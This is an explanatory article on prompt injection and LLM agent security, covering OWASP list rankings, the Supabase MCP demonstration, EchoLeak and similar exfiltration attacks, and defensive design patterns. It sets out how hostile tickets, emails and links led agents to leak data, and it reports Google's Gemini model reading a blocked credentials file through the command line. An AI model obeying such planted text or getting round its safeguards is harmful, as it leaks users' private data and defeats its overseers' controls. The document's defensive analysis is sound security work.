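|---|---|---|
| The hostile email enters the prompt | TB01 | Filters and markers, which catch some attacks |
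| The model asks for a document search | TB02 | Code that allows only mail-reading during a summary |
| The search function fetches the file for the model | TB03 | A check, by the document store, of the employee's own permissions |
| The model asks to send the file | TB02 | Code that holds the message until the employee approves it |

If the employee works in sales and has no access to salary files, the check at TB03 stops the attack even when the model follows the email's instructions. An employee in human resources is allowed to read the file, so the check lets it through and the controls at TB02 have to stop the attack. Treating the model like a typical user limits the attacker to what the victim can access, which for a senior manager may be most of the company's documents.

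OWASP recommended in 2023 that applications ask for the user's approval before sending or deleting email. It also warned that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it. The approval window should therefore take the recipient and attachment from the function call, not from the model's description of it. Even if the window shows the correct details, an employee who approves forty messages a day may stop reading them.

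Letting an assistant only read mail while it writes a summary does not depend on anyone paying attention. But a strict version would also block requests such as "do what Anna asks in her email", which is the kind of errand people want assistants for. The NCSC acknowledged this drawback. According to The Record, it pointed to one proposed defence whose author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

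### The OWASP list and its changing numbers

Steve Wilson recalls in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book, that the list began when he showed ChatGPT some entries from OWASP's list for websites and asked for an LLM version. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who wrote the original website list in 2001, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Human contributors then wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting.

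The Application Security Podcast introduced Klondike as a member of the project's core team. He is credited as original author of the two entries he helped write, LLM01 on prompt injection and LLM02 on insecure output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. Both entries had these numbers in the version 0.5 draft of the list (OWASP, 2023) and kept them in the October 2023 release. They correspond to numbers 1 and 5 in Klondike's threat model, and OWASP cited his post under each. But the project did not accept his exclusions, and it listed data poisoning as LLM03, denial of service as LLM04, and overreliance on a model's answers, including false ones, as LLM09.

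Klondike and Wilson presented the list at RSA Conference, a large security industry event, in 2024, while the 2023 numbering was still current. According to its abstract, their talk, *Securing AI Apps with the OWASP Top Ten for Large Language Models*, would offer strategies for reducing the risks and building safer applications. The numbers have since changed twice. In the 2025 edition, LLM02 became sensitive information disclosure and output handling moved to fifth place, so a reader who checks Klondike's credit for "LLM02" against a recent edition will find the wrong risk. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* still cites his post.

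The OWASP GenAI Security Project released the newest edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, in early August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order, which ranks output handling last.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Insecure (later "improper") output handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
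| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Data poisoning | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Denial of service (later "unbounded consumption") | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| Overreliance (later "misinformation") | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |

OWASP based earlier editions on expert votes. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Invicti, the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Invicti says output handling fell in the ranking because other risks became more urgent, and notes that OWASP widened the entry to cover text that a model sends to terminals and code editors.

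### The dispute over hallucination

Klondike also left hallucinations, or fabricated answers, off his list, reasoning that an LLM only predicts likely text, which can be false. He called this "not a bug, it's a feature" and concluded that security professionals should plan around it as a known limitation.

Shostack agrees about the mechanism. He writes that LLMs are always hallucinating, in the sense that true and false answers come out of the same process. He nevertheless includes hallucination among the eight threats in PHANTOM-B, a checklist he designed as a counterpart to STRIDE for the LLM parts of a system. The other seven are prompt injection, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), answers nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. His question is what can go wrong, and an invented reference in a legal or medical document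 is something going wrong even if the model is working as designed. (He adds that LLMs are "shockingly bad at math", which was out of date by July 2026, when he published the paper.)

Much of this disagreement is about words, since one man is listing vulnerabilities and the other threats. But Klondike's argument would also exclude prompt injection, which he puts first on his list, because prompt injection is just as much a consequence of next-token prediction as a false answer is.

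Klondike's own definition of a vulnerability creates another difficulty. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malware under one of the invented names and wait for a developer to install it, a danger that OWASP included in its 2025 entry on output handling. This attack exploits a false answer without touching the prompt, so it falls outside number 5 in the threat model, which concerns output that outsiders control through the prompt. Klondike could fairly answer that the weakness is the unchecked installation, and his remedy of distrusting all output would prevent the attack, but a developer using his list as a checklist could still miss the problem.

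The incident data also support Shostack. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom of the 2026 list, while a ranking based on incidents alone would have placed it near the top. No other risk had a wider gap between the two rankings. Developers can accept Klondike's explanation of why models make things up and still include false answers in their threat models.

### How well current models resist

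Prompt injection shows the opposite gap. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the 2026 top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it or if companies fixed their own assistants without disclosing the problem. We cannot tell from the databases whether OWASP is right, because people do not report failed attacks.

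A success rate measured in model tests means little without the number of attempts an attacker makes. Suppose a model resists 99% of injections. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of at least one success. If the model resists 99.9%, the chance is 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, and sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent. Copies of one message tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

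Detection can also come too late. In the case Willison discussed, Anthropic's Claude detected that an attacker had compromised its machine and tried to clean up. But a separate safety classifier, which had let the malware start, blocked Claude's command to stop it.

Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", and the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, thinks it may never be totally mitigated the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC's reasoning applies to models that read instructions and data as one sequence, so it might not apply to a different design. For the models companies use now, OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. Wilson, in the announcement by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), likewise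 called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. Klondike proposed essentially the same remedy in 2023. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place to use an LLM.

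## Agents, excessive privileges and data theft

An agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop with a set of tools. The program sends the model a goal and a description of each tool. The model answers with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a search term or a database query. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back, repeating until the model gives a final answer. Max Corbridge, who attacks companies' systems with their permission, gives an example on SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026). A chatbot can look up flights from London to Zurich, but an agent can book one, which requires access to the user's bank.

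The model only produces text. The program turns that text into actions, using whatever keys and passwords the developer has given it. A user may notice a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it, but an agent that has been misled may have spent money before the user reads anything. Every tool result also goes into the prompt for the next step. This helps an attacker, because a hostile web page that the agent opens at step three can change what it does at step four.

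### Root access and the Supabase demonstration

The classic example of a confused deputy is a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to the directory containing the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. An agent is in the same position when it reads text from strangers and has a database key that they lack. The database runs the agent's query because the key is valid, but checking the key can't show whether the query originated in a stranger's text.

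In July 2025 Klondike recalled warning at the 2024 RSA Conference against giving an AI root access, meaning an administrator's unrestricted rights. As a new example he linked to *When AI Has Root*, a post by the security vendor Pomerium about a "data leak" involving the database company Supabase. This was a demonstration by researchers at General Analysis, though Pomerium calls it an incident. In September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) said there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way.

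*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researchers' scenario, in which a support desk keeps its tickets in a Supabase database. Customers can create tickets and add messages to them. Support staff can read and answer tickets but cannot open sensitive tables. The developer uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and connects it to the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside tools. This connection uses a key called `service_role`, which can run any query on any table.

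An attacker files a ticket that contains instructions for the agent. When the developer asks to see the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions and follows them. It copies a private table of access tokens (credentials for other services) into a new message on the ticket. The attacker then refreshes the page and reads the tokens.

Supabase objects to the claim that the attack "bypassed" row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user can see. The objection is fair, because the rules worked as designed and the `service_role` key is exempt from them. If the agent had connected with the support staff's rights instead of that key, it could still have read the ticket and tried to follow its instructions, but the database would have blocked the query for the tokens.

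Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Here one connection supplied all three. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only setting, which stops the agent from sending data out by writing it to the ticket. But an agent that also has a web browser can still send data out through the browser. Corbridge uses the same phrase for a vulnerable model, many connections and security tools that have not caught up. Willison's version is more useful to developers because they can remove one of his three elements but can do little about a model's vulnerability.

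Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using LLM classifiers to detect dangerous content. It found that these reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and it now advises developers never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. They can use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. The advice is sound, but a developer investigating one customer's problem may need that customer's actual records, and Supabase acknowledges that many people who build software with AI work directly on the live database.

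### Leaks through links and images

An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending it. LLMs often format answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the chat window turns into a formatted page. If the answer includes an image, the browser requests it from the address the model wrote. That address can have extra text on the end, which the server can record. If an attacker's instructions get the model to write an image address on the attacker's server with a customer's phone number on the end, the attacker receives the number as soon as the answer appears. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

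Klondike discussed this kind of leak in the first of his two 2025 interviews on The MLSecOps Podcast. The second came out on 14 May, and four weeks later Aim Security published the best-known example, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). This was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and company files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past three defences.

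The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts missed the email's instructions because the attacker had worded them as a request to the human reader. A second filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise a less common Markdown syntax for them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything, and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

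Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Neither company knew of any attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That overstates it, since the only known attacks were the researchers' own. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an injected prompt put data from the user's inbox into a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required a click.

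Other companies' lists of approved addresses have failed in similar ways. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes an email assistant, Superhuman, that allowed images from a Google domain. Google Forms runs on that domain and will store data sent to it in an image request. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered.

Anthropic instead allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in search results or pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had bypassed this restriction by building a site with a separate link for each letter. The order in which Claude opened the links spelled out the user's name. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links it found inside fetched pages, which blocks the attack but also prevents a good deal of ordinary browsing.

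Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by not displaying links at all. That fix would not have helped against ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, because the agent opened the attacker's address itself from OpenAI's servers. The victim's employer might have found no trace of the request in its logs.

### Least privilege and out-of-band authorisation

The description of the second interview on The MLSecOps Podcast names two defences for agents, "least-privilege APIs and out-of-band auth". An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and a least-privilege API offers an agent only the data and operations its task requires. Out-of-band authorisation means that permission comes through a channel the model cannot read or write, such as a confirmation on the user's phone. Hostile text may persuade the model to ask for something, but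 it cannot make the model grant the request. ("Auth" can also be short for authentication, which would fit Klondike's earlier advice that users should prove their identity to the data store directly.)

Corbridge puts least privilege first too. The most common mistake he sees is giving agents access to everything because it is convenient. Narrowing an interface can also keep hostile text away from an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a booking assistant. Limiting the assistant to the user's own calendar rights stops a malicious user from looking up a colleague's appointments, but it does not protect a user from instructions hidden in an invitation that someone else sent. If the interface returns only free time slots, without event descriptions, the assistant never reads the invitation, but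 it also can't tell the user what a meeting is about.

Narrow privileges suit an agent with a narrow job, such as closing routine support tickets. Corbridge concedes that they are hard to apply to a general office assistant, which people want because it can access their mail and files. EchoLeak shows how much damage is still possible with such an assistant, even though Copilot could read only what the employee could read and could not send email.

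Least privilege also doesn't protect against a malicious tool. Corbridge describes an MCP server that posed as the official one from Postmark, an email delivery company. It forwarded mail correctly for a few days to gain trust, then began copying every message to an attacker. An agent allowed only to send email would still have leaked everything it sent.

Out-of-band approval could have stopped the Supabase attack if the developer had read the query before accepting it. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because displaying an answer does not normally require approval. Even a careful reader can miss data hidden as invisible characters in an outgoing email, a risk that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list for email assistants.

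The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. One of Corbridge's clients, a hedge fund, requires a person to approve each request before an agent writes or changes data. That was manageable with five or ten agents, but the fund now has thousands, and some employees review requests full-time. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 agents each made ten requests a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours a day, enough work for ten people.

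### Designing agents around untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider user confirmation and sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment) good practice for every agent, but do not rely on them. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. A least-privilege API sets the same limits for the whole task. The paper's six design patterns also separate deciding what to do from reading untrusted text.

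| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests outside the list fail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | An attacker can change the content passed to those tools |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An attacker can get their own document misjudged |
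| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | An attacker can corrupt what the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | An attacker can still alter content, such as the body of an email |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | An attacker can still influence the first step, such as a database query |

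Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one message to the boss's address before it sees any calendar entries. A hostile entry can change the message but cannot add a second recipient. The pattern would probably also have stopped the Supabase attack. The developer asked only to see some tickets, so the plan would have needed one query, and instructions in a ticket could not have added a second query to fetch the tokens.

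The pattern offers less protection when the attacker is a legitimate recipient. If the user asks the assistant to answer an attacker's email, the plan already includes searching for information and replying to that address. Instructions hidden in the email can then influence what the assistant searches for and puts in the reply. The dual LLM pattern does not fully solve this either, because the model that drafts the reply has to read the hostile email and may have sensitive information in its context.

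Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications. Their recommendation goes further than Klondike's two defences and would be a bigger change for customers, who would have to give up the single assistant that does everything.

Corbridge's advice from 2026 is less strict. He recommends least privilege first, then sandboxing where practical, then filters as an extra layer. Human approval comes last, and he calls it contentious, recalling that people at the launch of OWASP's list of risks for agents debated whether to recommend it at all. He also advises companies to monitor agents' actions and written reasoning, which is reasonable, though his company sells monitoring for agents. Pomerium, which calls a central gateway "the only viable architectural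 choice", also sells one.

### Klondike's view on general intelligence

Klondike also said in July 2025 that LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He cited *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), which examines whether a model that makes accurate predictions has learned the laws behind them.

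The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most LLMs, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters and predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of gravitational force and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

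$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

A model that had learned this law from the orbits should have needed few examples, but the tested model's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas to describe the predictions and found a different one for each of five samples. Three of the five left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

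Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same moves as the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models may rely on shortcuts that work for their original task but fail on new ones.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not prove understanding. It is much weaker evidence for Klondike's forecast, because the main experiments used small models trained on a single kind of data, and the researchers tested for specific rules, not general intelligence. By the end of 2026, systems built on LLMs had found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, and could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer over a day. These achievements make it harder to defend a flat "no" to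 the question of whether LLMs will lead to AGI, but they do not settle it, partly because people disagree about what would count as AGI.

The case for restricting agents holds either way, because a more capable agent can still be deceived, as people can, and can do more harm with the same credentials. In November 2025, Willison described an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, whose file-reading tools blocked access to a protected file of credentials. A web page misled the tool's Gemini model, which found that it could read the file through the command line instead. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.
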